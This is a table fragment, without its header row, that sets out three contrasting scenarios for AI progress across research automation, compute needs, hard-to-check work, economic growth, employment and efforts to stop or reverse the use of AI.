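| Inventing training methods | Agents match the best unseen human methods on their own | Agents do the engineering, people supply most of the ideas | Agents still achieve a small fraction of the human gain |
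| Need for computing power | Progress speeds up with the same computers | Progress speeds up only when companies add computers | More computers bring smaller gains |
| Work that is hard to check | Improves as suddenly as mathematics did | Improves a few years behind mathematics | Stays below the standard for an employee |
| Economic growth | Passes 10 per cent a year in a rich country | Runs a point or two above normal for years | Stays normal while AI revenue levels off |
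| Employment | Falls in most occupations within a few years | Shifts between occupations | Recovers in the exposed jobs |
| Attempts to stop or reverse the use of AI | Fail even with strong political support | Succeed in some fields at a high cost | Are hardly necessary |
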